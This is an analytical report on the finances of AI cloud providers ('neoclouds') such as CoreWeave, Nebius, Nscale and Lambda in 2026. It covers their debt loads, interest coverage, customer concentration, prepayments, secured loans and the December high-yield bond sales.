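CoreWeave had by far the largest known debts, and its operating profit covered only a quarter of its interest. However, it had little need to refinance bonds before 2030. Nebius owed less but planned to spend more relative to its size. Nscale and Lambda had very large commitments from Anthropic and needed outside money to fulfill them. Most of the 200 firms Musk mentioned are small and private and publish very little.

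Six measures help to judge how badly a neocloud would suffer when lenders pull back.

| Measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Operating profit compared with interest | A firm that earns less than its interest loses money even when its machines are full. |
| Debt due within two years | The firm must repay it from rent or borrow again at today's rates. |
| Spending not yet funded | The firm may have promised machines it cannot pay for. |
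| Share of capacity under contract | Rent from customers without contracts can stop at any time. |
| Dependence on one or two customers | One late payment or cancellation can affect the whole company. |
| Customers' credit | A contract is worth little if the customer cannot pay. |

Operating profit is a strict measure of whether a firm can pay its interest because it subtracts depreciation, which takes no cash. The hypothetical $100 million block from the earlier sections makes an operating profit of $6 million a year if its chips last five years. First-year interest on a $70 million loan at 9% is $5.8 million, so operating profit barely covers it. But the block brings in $26 million of cash a year and owes its lenders $17.4 million, including principal. A neocloud whose operating profit falls short of its interest may therefore be able to pay its lenders for years.

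### CoreWeave

CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million in the third quarter of 2026 but owed $846 million in interest. Its net loss grew to $709 million, from $110 million a year earlier, even though revenue rose 168% (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

The table below follows CoreWeave through 2026. Figures for the first two quarters come from the accounts CoreWeave (2026) published in August and from its March report. The forecasts for the last quarter are based on the company's guidance for the year, and partly on calculations by the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*.

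| | January to March | April to June | July to September | October to December (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.08 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion | $4.7 to $5.0 billion |
| Operating profit | -$144 million | -$49 million | $207 million | |
| Adjusted operating profit, mainly leaving out share-based pay | $21 million | $128 million | $379 million | $747 to $847 million |
| Interest | $536 million | $640 million | $846 million | $1.05 to $1.15 billion |
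| Free cash flow | -$4.7 billion | -$5.7 billion | -$7.5 billion | |
| Debt at the end of the quarter | $24.9 billion | $35.1 billion | $46.9 billion | |

CoreWeave's debt nearly doubled between March and September, but its operating profit grew roughly enough to cover the added interest. Total interest still exceeded operating profit by $680 million in the first quarter, $689 million in the second and $639 million in the third. On the adjusted measure, the company's guidance implies a shortfall of $200 million to $400 million in the fourth quarter, down from $467 million in the third.

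Higher rental prices explain part of the improvement. Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave raised prices about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. CoreWeave raised its revenue and profit forecasts but did not change its forecast for the amount of power in use at the end of the year. If GPU rents fell, CoreWeave would lose some of the expected profit while still owing interest on its debt.

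The table also understates total interest, because accounting rules let a company add the interest on unfinished data centers to the cost of building them instead of counting it as an expense. CoreWeave did this with $97 million of interest in the first quarter.

CoreWeave had enough cash to pay its interest. Its operations brought in $1.98 billion in the third quarter after interest payments, but that figure included $2.13 billion in advance payments from customers. Without those advances, cash from operations would have been slightly negative, partly because CoreWeave was slow to collect from customers, who owed it $1.7 billion more at the end of the quarter than at the start. CoreWeave also spent $9.4 billion on equipment, most of it from outside funding.

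CoreWeave's debts fall due steadily rather than all at once. In its quarterly report for March, CoreWeave (2026) listed $25.1 billion of debt, of which $11.7 billion was due by the end of 2027. Most of the early repayments were on GPU loans and supplier credit. Bonds, including convertibles, made up $6.3 billion, with the first due in June 2030. By the end of June, CoreWeave owed $35.1 billion, with $7.5 billion due within a year.

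Customers' rent is meant to cover these payments. In March, CoreWeave expected to earn about $35.6 billion over the next two years from contracts it had already signed. In the June quarter, it kept 59% of its revenue before interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay. At that margin, the $35.6 billion would leave $21 billion, enough to cover the scheduled repayments and the interest on the March debt. But CoreWeave had to buy more machines to earn much of that revenue, and it has borrowed heavily since March to buy them.

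Global Data Center Hub puts CoreWeave's recourse debt, for which lenders can pursue CoreWeave itself, at $41.6 billion, or 89% of the total. Only about $5.3 billion is like the March loan for Meta's machines, which gives lenders almost no claim on the parent company. If one financing vehicle failed, the rest of the company could therefore lose cash.

CoreWeave's debt figures leave out the rent it owes on its data centers. Its lease liabilities, the present value of rent it has promised to pay, doubled from about $8 billion in December 2025 to more than $16 billion in June 2026. As of March, it had signed further leases worth $40.7 billion that had not yet started. That figure excluded a 16-year lease on a 525-megawatt site, which will cost between $18.7 billion and $19.6 billion.

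If CoreWeave ran short of money for chips, it would still owe rent under these leases on buildings that earned nothing, and customers waiting for machines in those buildings might be entitled to cancel their contracts.

By the end of September, CoreWeave had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power and was using just over 1.7. In June, it was using 1.5 gigawatts and owned property and equipment that had cost about $53 billion, including machines it was still installing. At the same cost per gigawatt, equipping the remaining 2.9 gigawatts would cost roughly $100 billion. This estimate is rough because some of the $53 billion was for sites that had not opened, and newer chips may cost more. CoreWeave can spread the work over several years, but its own cash flow will cover little of the cost for now.

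CoreWeave's 2026 budget was a smaller problem, because the large unfunded sums are for 2027 and later. The company planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 and had spent about $31 billion by the end of September, which left $6 billion to $8 billion for the last quarter. It expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits over roughly the same period.

**Contracts and customers.** CoreWeave's high share of capacity under contract is a strength. Customers with commitments supplied 98% of its revenue in the first quarter, and its backlog rose from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that CoreWeave had started delivering on contracts that made up more than half of the June backlog, and that he expected the share to pass two-thirds by the end of the year. He also said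 that very little of its capacity was due for renewal soon, so a fall in rents would take time to reach most of its customers.

CoreWeave may have started delivery on a contract and still have many machines left to install, so Agrawal's figure is an upper limit on the part of the backlog free from construction risk.

CoreWeave relies on fewer big customers than most companies its size, though it relies less on a single one than it used to. Its largest customer supplied 72% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. A year later, the largest supplied 45% and the second-largest 20%. CoreWeave did not name them in its filing, but Microsoft was its largest customer for 2025 as a whole.

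CoreWeave's newer customers vary widely in creditworthiness. Meta committed another $21 billion in March 2026. OpenAI, which is below investment grade, has committed up to about $22.4 billion over several agreements, according to the newsletter longyield. That is about a sixth of CoreWeave's September backlog, although CoreWeave has already delivered some of what OpenAI committed to buy. As business from AI labs replaces Microsoft's share of revenue, CoreWeave depends less on one company but more on the AI industry's continued growth.

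Some of CoreWeave's customers are also its investors. The trading firm Jane Street, reportedly one of the customers behind the August loan, bought $1 billion of CoreWeave shares in the second quarter. This gives Jane Street a reason to help CoreWeave through a difficult period, but a single slump could reduce both the value of its stake and its need for GPUs.

Shareholders' equity gives lenders little protection against losses. In June, CoreWeave had $77.1 billion in assets and $72.0 billion in liabilities on its books, which left $5.0 billion in equity. An 11% cut in the value of its property and equipment would have wiped that out. The stock market valued the company at roughly $30 billion in early December because investors expect profits from contracts that are not counted among its assets.

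### Nebius and IREN

Supporters of Nebius and IREN argue that both are sounder than CoreWeave because they carry less expensive debt and rent to very strong customers. Nebius's third-quarter results support the claim about debt. The figures for revenue, profit and interest come from 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期* (2026), and those for planned spending from 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026), both Chinese news reports.

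| July to September 2026 | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | $981 million |
| Operating profit | $207 million | $50.4 million |
| Interest | $846 million | $112.5 million |
| Operating profit as a share of interest | 24% | 45% |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 11% |
| Net loss | $709 million | $37.5 million |
| Planned capital spending in 2026 | $37 to $39 billion | About $27 billion |
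| Planned spending compared with a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |

Nebius also did not earn enough to cover its interest, but it came closer than CoreWeave. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, however, were $466 million, about four times its interest. Its loss included a one-time cost of $49.5 million to persuade holders of convertible bonds to exchange them for shares. Such an exchange reduces the company's debt but leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

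Convertible bonds also make Nebius's financing look cheaper than it is, because their low interest rate leaves out the cost to shareholders. They are still safer than ordinary bonds for a firm whose shares are rising. If the shares fall and stay low, bondholders will want cash when the bonds mature.

Nebius's customers have good credit. Microsoft agreed in September 2025 to pay Nebius about $17.4 billion through 2031, and Meta is another large customer. The spread on a Nebius loan reported in September was less than half the spread on CoreWeave's August loan for weaker customers.

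On planned spending, though, Nebius is more exposed than CoreWeave. It expects to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, at least ten times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nebius would have to provide $4 billion to $4.5 billion itself if lenders advanced 90% of that, or $12 billion to $13.5 billion if they advanced 70%. Its adjusted earnings after interest are only $1.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. They are growing fast, since revenue rose 68% in a single quarter, but Nebius will probably need a lot of money from shareholders, bond buyers or customers even if lenders offer their best terms.

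The company aims to break even by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). Breaking even would not pay for growth on this scale. Its shares fell sharply after the results, which included the higher spending plans and a revenue forecast below analysts' expectations.

Unlike CoreWeave, Nebius also has to replace or repay a 364-day bridge loan from Citi by autumn 2027, whatever lenders are charging then. Its bonds fell to record lows along with CoreWeave's in October, a sign that bond investors were not treating it as a safe alternative.

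Nebius is therefore in better condition than CoreWeave if both stop growing, but it would face a larger shortfall if both carried out their plans and lenders refused to help. Which firm is more exposed depends on how much of its planned spending Nebius could cancel. It could delay machines meant for new customers, but it has to build what it has promised to Microsoft and Meta.

IREN depends even more on one strong customer, Microsoft, which has the highest possible credit rating. Their $9.7 billion contract averages $1.94 billion a year. Microsoft is unlikely to run out of money, so the greater risk for IREN is finishing a site late, which would delay Microsoft's payments.

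The prepayment of about $1.9 billion reduces the amount IREN has to borrow. IREN also owns its sites and power connections, so it can offer lenders collateral besides chips. Like Nebius, it has also sold convertible bonds. Its 2022 defaults may lead some lenders to ask for stronger guarantees.

### Nscale, Lambda and Firmus

Contracts with Anthropic had become very important among the larger neoclouds that had not yet gone public. The table compares several firms' customers.

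| Neocloud | Large known customers | Customers' credit |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic | Mixed |
| Nebius | Microsoft, Meta | Investment grade |
| IREN | Microsoft | Highest investment grade |
| Nscale | Anthropic, Microsoft | Anthropic one step below investment grade, from a smaller agency; Microsoft at the top |
| Lambda | Anthropic | One step below investment grade, from a smaller agency |

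Anthropic has committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, which are very large sums for companies still preparing to list. Rough estimates of how much money each might need assume that Anthropic pays evenly over five years and that equipment earns 40% of its cost in rent each year, as in the invented block. CoreWeave's accounts give a slightly lower ratio, about 35% for the first quarter of 2026, so the estimates are more likely to be too low than too high.

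| | Nscale | Lambda |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitment | $45 billion | $35 billion |
| Yearly rent over five years | $9 billion | $7 billion |
| Cost of equipment | $22.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Firm's own share if lenders advance 90% | $2.25 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Firm's own share if lenders advance 70% | $6.75 billion | $5.25 billion |

Lenders advanced up to 90% on Nscale's loan for machines serving Microsoft, but only 70% on CoreWeave's August loan, which reportedly funds machines for Anthropic and two trading firms. The 70% figure is the better guide to what lenders will advance on machines rented to Anthropic, unless a stronger company such as Google guarantees the rent.

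Nscale's share price matters to its lenders as well as its owners. The company reportedly lowered its target valuation for its listing from $30 billion toward $16 billion. If it had to raise $6.75 billion from new shareholders, they would own 18% of the company at the higher valuation and 30% at the lower one. Existing owners might respond by having the company sell fewer shares and borrow more, which would leave lenders with less protection.

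Microsoft also reportedly withdrew from one of Nscale's sites in the UK. The Ward County contract still gives Nscale a very strong customer, but losing business from Microsoft while adding $45 billion from Anthropic lowers the average credit quality of its customers. The change also makes Nscale more dependent on a single company, as Lambda is.

Many lenders therefore share the risk that Anthropic will be unable to pay. On the same five-year assumption, it would owe Nscale and Lambda a combined $16 billion a year, on top of the $15 billion a year it pays SpaceX. It is also a customer behind CoreWeave's August loan and Volta's project in Norway. An investor who lends to all four neoclouds still depends heavily on one tenant. Anthropic's third-quarter results were strong, so the risk is that its finances weaken over the next five years.

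Lenders will also want to know how easily Anthropic could end a contract. Its agreement with SpaceX lets either side withdraw with 90 days' notice. SpaceX can bear that risk because it has other income. A lender would probably not finance five years of chips for Nscale or Lambda on such terms, and a commitment that Anthropic could cancel would support much less borrowing than its stated value suggests.

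According to Gibson, GlobalData's analysts expect successful listings by Nscale and Lambda to make it easier for other neoclouds to raise money, and failed ones to speed up consolidation. Both companies need investors to believe that a young company can safely build tens of billions of dollars of capacity for an AI lab. If investors reject that argument for the first company to list, the second will find it harder to sell shares.

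Firmus, an Australian neocloud, reduced its planned listing and then halted it in mid-October. A firm that halts its listing can look for private investors or build more slowly, but it will find borrowing harder.

Crusoe, another large private company, is exposed in a different way because it develops data centers as well as renting out GPUs. Its best-known project, in Abilene, Texas, houses computers that Oracle runs for OpenAI. Oracle, which has an investment-grade rating, owes the rent, so the project's lenders depend on OpenAI only indirectly, through Oracle's willingness to keep paying if OpenAI runs into trouble. The price of insurance against an Oracle default had reached a record high in the autumn.

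### Small private firms

Most of the companies in Musk's count are much smaller than these. Private companies in the United States do not have to publish their accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much interest most of them owe or when their loans are due. GlobalData's analysts say few of the many new entrants have strong financial backing and the rest will have to merge or find a buyer.

Small neoclouds can pay for chips in several ways. A leasing company can buy the servers and rent them to the neocloud, often with an option to buy them when the lease ends. A manufacturer can let the neocloud pay over several years, which is called vendor finance. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, will also make loans that banks avoid as too risky, usually at a higher interest rate.

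CoreWeave's filing for March 2026 gives some of the best public evidence on what such financing costs, because the company has used all three and still has loans from when it was much smaller. All the rates below except the last include fees as well as interest.

| Type of financing | Amount | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's oldest outstanding GPU loan, DDTL 1.0 | $1.4 billion | 15% |
| Loan from the investment firm Magnetar | $281 million | 12% |
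| Credit from equipment makers and a software supplier | $5.0 billion | 10% |
| CoreWeave's loan to a company that builds and runs a data center for it | Up to $305 million | 13% |

A small neocloud would probably pay more than 10% for vendor finance, since equipment makers value CoreWeave as a very large customer. CoreWeave is the lender on the last loan in the table, and the borrower pays 13% even though it has CoreWeave as a customer and has pledged its equipment. These rates are in line with the 11% or more that Burch and Margulies reported for newcomers in June, before credit tightened.

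The length of the loan can matter more than the rate. Suppose a small firm buys the hypothetical $100 million block with $20 million of its own money and borrows $80 million, which it repays in equal monthly payments. Running costs stay at $14 million a year. The last column shows how much of the full $40 million rent the firm must collect to pay its bills.

| Loan | Yearly payments | Share of full rent needed |
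|---|---|---|
| Five years at 11% | $20.9 million | 87% |
| Five years at 15% | $22.8 million | 92% |
| Three years at 11% | $31.4 million | 114% |

With a five-year loan at 11% interest, a firm that rents out its chips by the hour can leave them idle for about one hour in eight and still make its payments. At 15%, that falls to one hour in twelve. With a three-year loan, it cannot make its payments even if every chip is always in use, unless it charges higher rent, makes a larger down payment or leaves a lump sum to refinance at the end. CoreWeave's equipment leases usually last two years, although these may leave much of the purchase price due at the end.

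Rising rents gave many small firms some relief in 2026. A 22% rise, like the one in one-year B200 contracts between May and November, would bring the block's full rent to $48.8 million. The firm with the three-year loan could then pay its bills by collecting 93% of that rent. But only firms with chips to rent could benefit, and those that had already signed long contracts had to wait for the contracts to end.

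A firm that had ordered chips but not yet borrowed the money to pay for them was much worse off. At the delivery times suppliers quoted in June, servers ordered in August would arrive between October and December, when the balance would usually be due. If its lender withdrew in October, a firm that had put 20% down on $100 million of servers would have to find the other $80 million within weeks or risk losing its $20 million deposit. It might be able to pass the order to another buyer while chips were scarce, but it could still owe rent on the building it had reserved for the servers.

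By contrast, a credit freeze may hardly affect a small neocloud that has nearly paid off its chips. It may never grow into a serious competitor, but a lack of new credit would not force it to close. Marketplaces that own no chips depend even less on lenders, though they would lose business if their suppliers failed.

Help from Nvidia might decide which of the weaker firms survive. In October, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* questioned how many young AI cloud companies the market and Nvidia could support. Nvidia has reason to concentrate its help on the companies that buy the most chips, because it can easily replace a neocloud customer with one small cluster.

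Small firms owe much less than CoreWeave. If each owed $50 million, it would take more than 900 of them to match CoreWeave's debt in September.

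## How have neoclouds raised money since October?

Since October, the larger neoclouds have raised money from customers, from lenders who rely on those customers' contracts, and from suppliers. CoreWeave had the most funding to replace, because unsecured debt supplied almost half of its outside money in the table below for the first nine months of 2026. The table uses figures from Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (2026).

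| CoreWeave's source of money, January to September 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unsecured notes and convertible bonds | $14.5 billion |
| Loans to its special-purpose vehicles, after repayments | $8.0 billion |
| Supplier credit and other parent borrowing | $3.4 billion |
| Customer prepayments | $3.5 billion |
| New shares sold privately | $3.0 billion |

On 10 November, CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that "at current yields" the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027. He expected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt of any kind in that period, Dina reports. His statement leaves CoreWeave free to sell bonds again if yields fall.

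It has several substitutes, and other neoclouds can use some of them.

| Source of money | Cost to the neocloud | Who could lose money if it fails | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer prepayment | Often no interest, but perhaps a lower rent | The customer | Firms with scarce capacity and rich customers |
| Loan secured on a strong customer's contract | About 7 to 7.5% | The lenders, mainly if the customer also stops paying | Firms that serve companies like Meta or Microsoft |
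| New shares | No interest, but existing owners hold less of the company | Shareholders | Listed firms, and private ones with willing investors |
| Bridge loan | Interest that may rise during the loan, then the cost of replacing it | The bank | Firms that a bank expects to refinance |
| Supplier credit | About 10% for CoreWeave in March | The supplier | Mostly large buyers of chips |
| Guarantee from a larger company | Depends on the deal | The guarantor, up to the amount it has promised | Firms whose projects help the guarantor |

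### Customer prepayments

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, expected "approximately $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits" within three months of the November results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026). That would be nearly eight times the monthly pace of the first nine months of the year. CoreWeave said the money would come from signed contracts. It also said customers had prepaid on 70% of its deals in 2026, and some had paid the full contract value upfront.

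A prepayment works like a loan that the neocloud repays in computing power. The hypothetical $100 million block of GPUs from the earlier sections rents for $40 million a year, or $200 million over five years. Suppose the customer pays 20% of that, $40 million, at the start, and the neocloud deducts $8 million from each year's bill. The customer then pays $32 million a year, and over five years the neocloud gives back the $40 million it received, without interest.

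A customer that prepays may want a lower bill in return. If the customer negotiated the yearly bill down to $30 million, the neocloud would give up $10 million a year for the $40 million prepayment, equivalent to borrowing at about 8%. The bill would have to fall to about $28 million before the prepayment cost as much as a bond at 15%. Both sides can gain because a company like Microsoft can raise money far more cheaply than a neocloud can.

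Prepayments also reduce what a neocloud can borrow from others. Cape Fear Advisors found that in the CoreWeave loan agreements that disclose how lenders value a contract, lenders subtract any money the customer has already paid. The table shows the effect on the block using the terms of CoreWeave's August loan, which has a 70% advance rate, 9.5% interest and a required coverage ratio of 1.35.

| | Without a prepayment | With a $40 million prepayment |
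|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash after running costs | $26 million | $18 million |
| Largest secured loan | $70 million | $53 million |
| Customer's prepayment | Nothing | $40 million |
| Money the neocloud must find elsewhere | $30 million | $7 million |

The prepayment reduces the neocloud's secured borrowing by $17 million but cuts its own share from $30 million to $7 million. Unsecured bonds used to pay for much of that share, so prepayments can be a better substitute for those bonds than the size of the prepayments alone suggests.

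A customer that prepays takes on a risk that bondholders used to bear, because it usually becomes an unsecured creditor if the neocloud fails. Global Data Center Hub argues that customers have become one of CoreWeave's key lenders, although prepayments do not appear in its reported debt.

Prepayments make customers' later bills smaller, so a company that relies on them must keep signing new customers to fund new construction. Customers pay years ahead mainly when they fear they won't get chips otherwise. They would have less reason to prepay if the surplus of GPUs that some brokers reported in late November grew.

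Nscale also takes prepayments, according to Second Order by TKN, which put its signed contracts at $103.4 billion in October. Firmus, by contrast, has to prepay up to $550 million by December for chips for its site in Batam, Indonesia. That deadline comes two months after it pulled a share sale that might have helped to pay for them.

### The loan for Meta's machines

In early December, CoreWeave raised $4.35 billion through its planned investment-grade loan, at 3 percentage points over SOFR. The initial terms had a spread of 3.25 points and implied a yield of at least 7.6%, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). The quarter-point cut would lower that to roughly 7.4%, within the range CoreWeave had told investors to expect.

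The banks had approached insurers and managers of collateralized loan obligations, funds that pool loans and sell slices of the pool to investors. CoreWeave stopped taking orders five hours early because demand was strong, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026).

The loan money stays in escrow until CoreWeave buys Nvidia chips for the data center in Dalton, Georgia (Faisal, 2026, *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%*). CoreWeave said the loan would cover more than 90% of the project's capital spending. If $4.35 billion covers that share, total capital spending is at most about $4.8 billion, and CoreWeave has to find less than $500 million itself.

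The debt probably stays on CoreWeave's balance sheet, although 金融界 reports that the structure keeps it off. CoreWeave's accounts include the similar March loan, on which it owed $4.6 billion at the end of September. Investors may treat such loans differently because the parent company has guaranteed so little of them, but the guarantee affects only who must repay the debt, not whether CoreWeave reports it.

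The lenders depend on Meta to pay, and Meta has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers working machines, so CoreWeave still bears the risk of delays and breakdowns. Under one of its older loans, DDTL 2.1, if CoreWeave and certain customers agree to shorten or reprice a contract, the repayment schedule stays the same unless the lenders consent to a change. CoreWeave then has to cover any shortfall with money from elsewhere in the company.

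### Whether CoreWeave's plan adds up

Analysts expect CoreWeave to spend about $46 billion in 2027 and to use up more than $27 billion of cash, according to 金融界. It would need nine or ten loans the size of December's to cover 90% of that spending, and would have to fund the other $4.6 billion itself. Many of its customers have weaker credit than Meta, however, and if lenders advanced only 70%, CoreWeave's share would be $13.8 billion.

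CoreWeave also must repay $11.0 billion of principal in 2027, up from the $6.2 billion it expected in June. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of the $11.0 billion falls outside the loans to CoreWeave's financing vehicles, so the parent company would have to repay $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion.

| CoreWeave in 2027 | If lenders advance 90% | If lenders advance 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Its share of $46 billion of spending | $4.6 billion | $13.8 billion |
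| Principal due outside the vehicles' loans | $4.7 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Total | $9.3 billion | $20.6 billion |

The table pairs the lower repayment estimate with the better loan terms to show the full range. The expected $9 billion of prepayments and $5 billion of parent-level debt total $14 billion, which would comfortably cover the first case but leave a gap of more than $6 billion in the second. CoreWeave can also use the rent left over after its vehicles have paid their lenders, but it must pay its overheads and the interest on its existing bonds from the same money.

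CoreWeave said its lenders can finance 70% to 100% of a deal's capital spending. Intrator told analysts that customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia would provide most of the capital the company needs in 2027, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. The plan therefore depends on signing more customers who can prepay or have good credit. Delays would also hurt the plan, because a late data center holds up both the loan and the rent.

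### New shares

CoreWeave set up a program in the third quarter to sell up to 35 million new shares. Selling all of them would raise $1.9 billion at the 3 December closing price of $54.62, compared with $1.3 billion at the low of $37.40 a week earlier.

CoreWeave's stock-market value of roughly $30 billion implies about 550 million existing shares, so selling all 35 million new shares would reduce each owner's stake by about 6%, for example from 10% of the company to 9.4%. The new shares could not put CoreWeave in default, because it would not have to repay them. If it instead raised $1.9 billion from bonds at 15%, it would owe about $287 million in interest every year and have to repay the full amount at the end.

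Selling shares is most useful for raising the part of a purchase that lenders don't finance. If lenders financed 90% of the cost, $1.9 billion would be enough to buy $19 billion of equipment, compared with $6.4 billion if they financed 70%. Even $19 billion is less than half of what analysts expect CoreWeave to spend in 2027, and selling many more shares would probably lower the share price.

Private neoclouds have to raise money from private investors or go public first, as Firmus tried to do. Their customers may find it easier to raise money. Anthropic went public in November in what *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) calls a record debut. The listing should make Anthropic a safer tenant for the neoclouds that depend on its contracts.

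### Nebius's bridge loan

Nebius borrowed $3.5 billion from Citi for 364 days. Second Order by TKN reports that the interest margin rises every 90 days, so Nebius would face four increases if it kept the loan for the full term, the last only days before repayment. If each increase were half a percentage point, together they would add about $27 million in interest. The rising margin encourages Nebius to refinance early, but the larger risk is not finding an affordable replacement before the loan is due.

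Nebius cannot repay $3.5 billion out of profits. It is two and a half times the company's yearly adjusted earnings after interest, at the rate of the third quarter, and Nebius has already planned to spend far more than those earnings on chips and buildings. It has four main ways to replace the loan:

- **A secured loan.** Nebius would need contracts and equipment that it has not already pledged to another lender. To borrow $3.5 billion, it would need $3.9 billion of equipment at a 90% advance rate or $5 billion at 70%. Its contracts with Microsoft and Meta should help it get the better rate.
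- **Unsecured bonds.** If Nebius had to pay 15%, as CoreWeave would, the interest would come to $525 million a year, more than a third of its adjusted earnings after existing interest.
- **Shares or convertible bonds.** These would cost much less in interest but leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.
- **Customer prepayments.** Microsoft or Meta could provide the money, though lenders would then count less of their future rent.

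Citi has taken the risk that none of these will be available in time. It presumably expects to be involved in the longer-term financing that replaces its loan, since banks often make bridge loans partly to earn fees on that financing. A small neocloud is unlikely to get such a loan because a bank needs to be confident that someone else will lend to the company within a year.

### Help from suppliers and guarantors

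Nvidia bought $2.0 billion of CoreWeave's new shares in the first nine months of 2026. If CoreWeave put that money toward equipment and borrowed the other 70% of the price, it could buy about $6.7 billion worth. If all of the equipment came from Nvidia, Nvidia would make a gross profit of about $5 billion, assuming the 75% margin cited earlier. Nvidia could therefore lose its whole investment and still make money, which helps to explain why it keeps investing in its customers. Its gain would be smaller if it would have sold the chips to someone else anyway.

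CoreWeave's suppliers also let it pay over time. This credit grew by $2.7 billion to $6.9 billion in the third quarter, and suppliers can claim repayment from the parent company. The parent can therefore still take on new obligations despite CoreWeave's promise to avoid unsecured debt. Supplier credit can be worse for existing bondholders than another bond, because a supplier may also have a claim on the equipment.

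A guarantor provides no cash upfront but promises to pay if a tenant does not, so a lender can rely on the guarantor's credit. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion on OpenAI's leases in Ohio. Google's backing of leases signed by the neocloud Fluidstack lets the landlords borrow to build. TensorWave, a neocloud that uses only AMD's chips, relies on AMD's credit for its $6.5 billion lease at a Texas campus owned by the developer Fermi.

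TensorWave's building still had no construction money by 30 October despite a rent guarantee, according to Second Order by TKN. Such a guarantee helps little if lenders doubt that the building will open. Guarantees also concentrate risk in a few companies. Google, Nvidia and AMD benefit from AI growth, so a slump that left tenants unable to pay would also hurt these guarantors, though Google could absorb large losses.

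### The December bond sales

The high-yield market began to reopen on 7 December, when TeraWulf offered about $5.25 billion of bonds and Applied Digital proposed $1.49 billion. Some lenders had been waiting for the US midterm elections in early November to pass. Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-generated summary of reports from Bloomberg and others, describes the sales as the end of a two-month freeze. Volta's $5 billion loan in October was an exception.

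Neither company had announced an interest rate by 8 December. Applied Digital warned that its sale depended on market conditions and might not go ahead, as Second Order by TKN noted in *Applied Digital proposes $1.49 billion of notes. The cash has not arrived* (2026).

| | TeraWulf | Applied Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds offered | About $5.25 billion, for five years | $1.49 billion, due in 2031 |
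| Site | Hawesville, Kentucky | Boyce, Louisiana |
| Capacity | 401 megawatts in three buildings | 150 megawatts in one building |
| Tenant | Anthropic | A subsidiary of Meta |
| Support | Google covers the rent for a time, and TeraWulf puts in about $1 billion | Applied Digital guarantees to fund completion |

TeraWulf expects its first capacity in the second half of 2027 and the rest in 2028. Anthropic's 20-year leases are worth about $19 billion, an average of $950 million a year. At a rate of 10%, interest on the bonds would be $525 million a year, which the rent would more than cover once the whole campus was open. But the rent would not be enough to repay the $5.25 billion by the end of 2031, so TeraWulf will have to refinance most of the debt then, with about 16 years of Anthropic's rent left to support new borrowing.

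Google's promise to cover Anthropic's rent may end before the bonds mature. It lasts until Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects around 2028. Bondholders could then depend on Anthropic alone for about three years. Rating agencies would by then consider Anthropic stronger than when it signed the lease in July, but they could later downgrade it.

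Applied Digital plans to use part of the money it raises to repay a bridge loan it took out on 20 November, according to secwatch.observer's *Applied Digital subsidiary proposes $1.49B senior secured notes due 2031* (2026). It is trying to replace short-term debt with long-term debt after only 17 days, and Nebius has to do the same within a year. But Applied Digital can offer investors a building leased to Meta.

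The rate on Applied Digital's new bonds will be a useful measure of the market. In June, Stan reported that the company paid about 7% on bonds for a building leased to CoreWeave. Meta is a much better tenant, so if the new bonds cost more than 7%, investors must want more for other risks, such as construction, or for lending to the industry at all.

The two sales are much weaker evidence about neoclouds. TeraWulf and Applied Digital are landlords that lease directly to Anthropic and Meta, and their lenders have a claim on buildings and power connections that should outlast several generations of chips. Successful sales would show that investors will again accept the risk of an unfinished building if a strong company has promised to pay for it, but not that anyone wants CoreWeave's unsecured bonds at 10% or a loan to a small neocloud without a famous customer.

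Neoclouds could still benefit, because landlords who can borrow can build for them, and banks that sell old loans can make new ones. But neoclouds could also lose business if Meta and Anthropic can lease buildings directly and finance the chips some other way.

### Smaller plans

On the day of the bond sales, the research service Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' 2027–2030 capital spending by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to Ad Valorem. Bloomberg Intelligence blamed high Treasury yields, a weak high-yield market, the cost of unsecured debt, and delays in getting power, permits and working equipment. It expected CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN and Nscale to be among the first affected.

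The new spending forecast averages $189 billion a year, down from $318 billion. That is still nearly three times the roughly $65 billion that CoreWeave and Nebius together planned to spend in 2026, so Bloomberg Intelligence expects the industry to keep growing, but more slowly. Lower spending also means less borrowing. If neoclouds had to raise 30% of the cost themselves, the amount they needed would fall from $95 billion a year to $57 billion.

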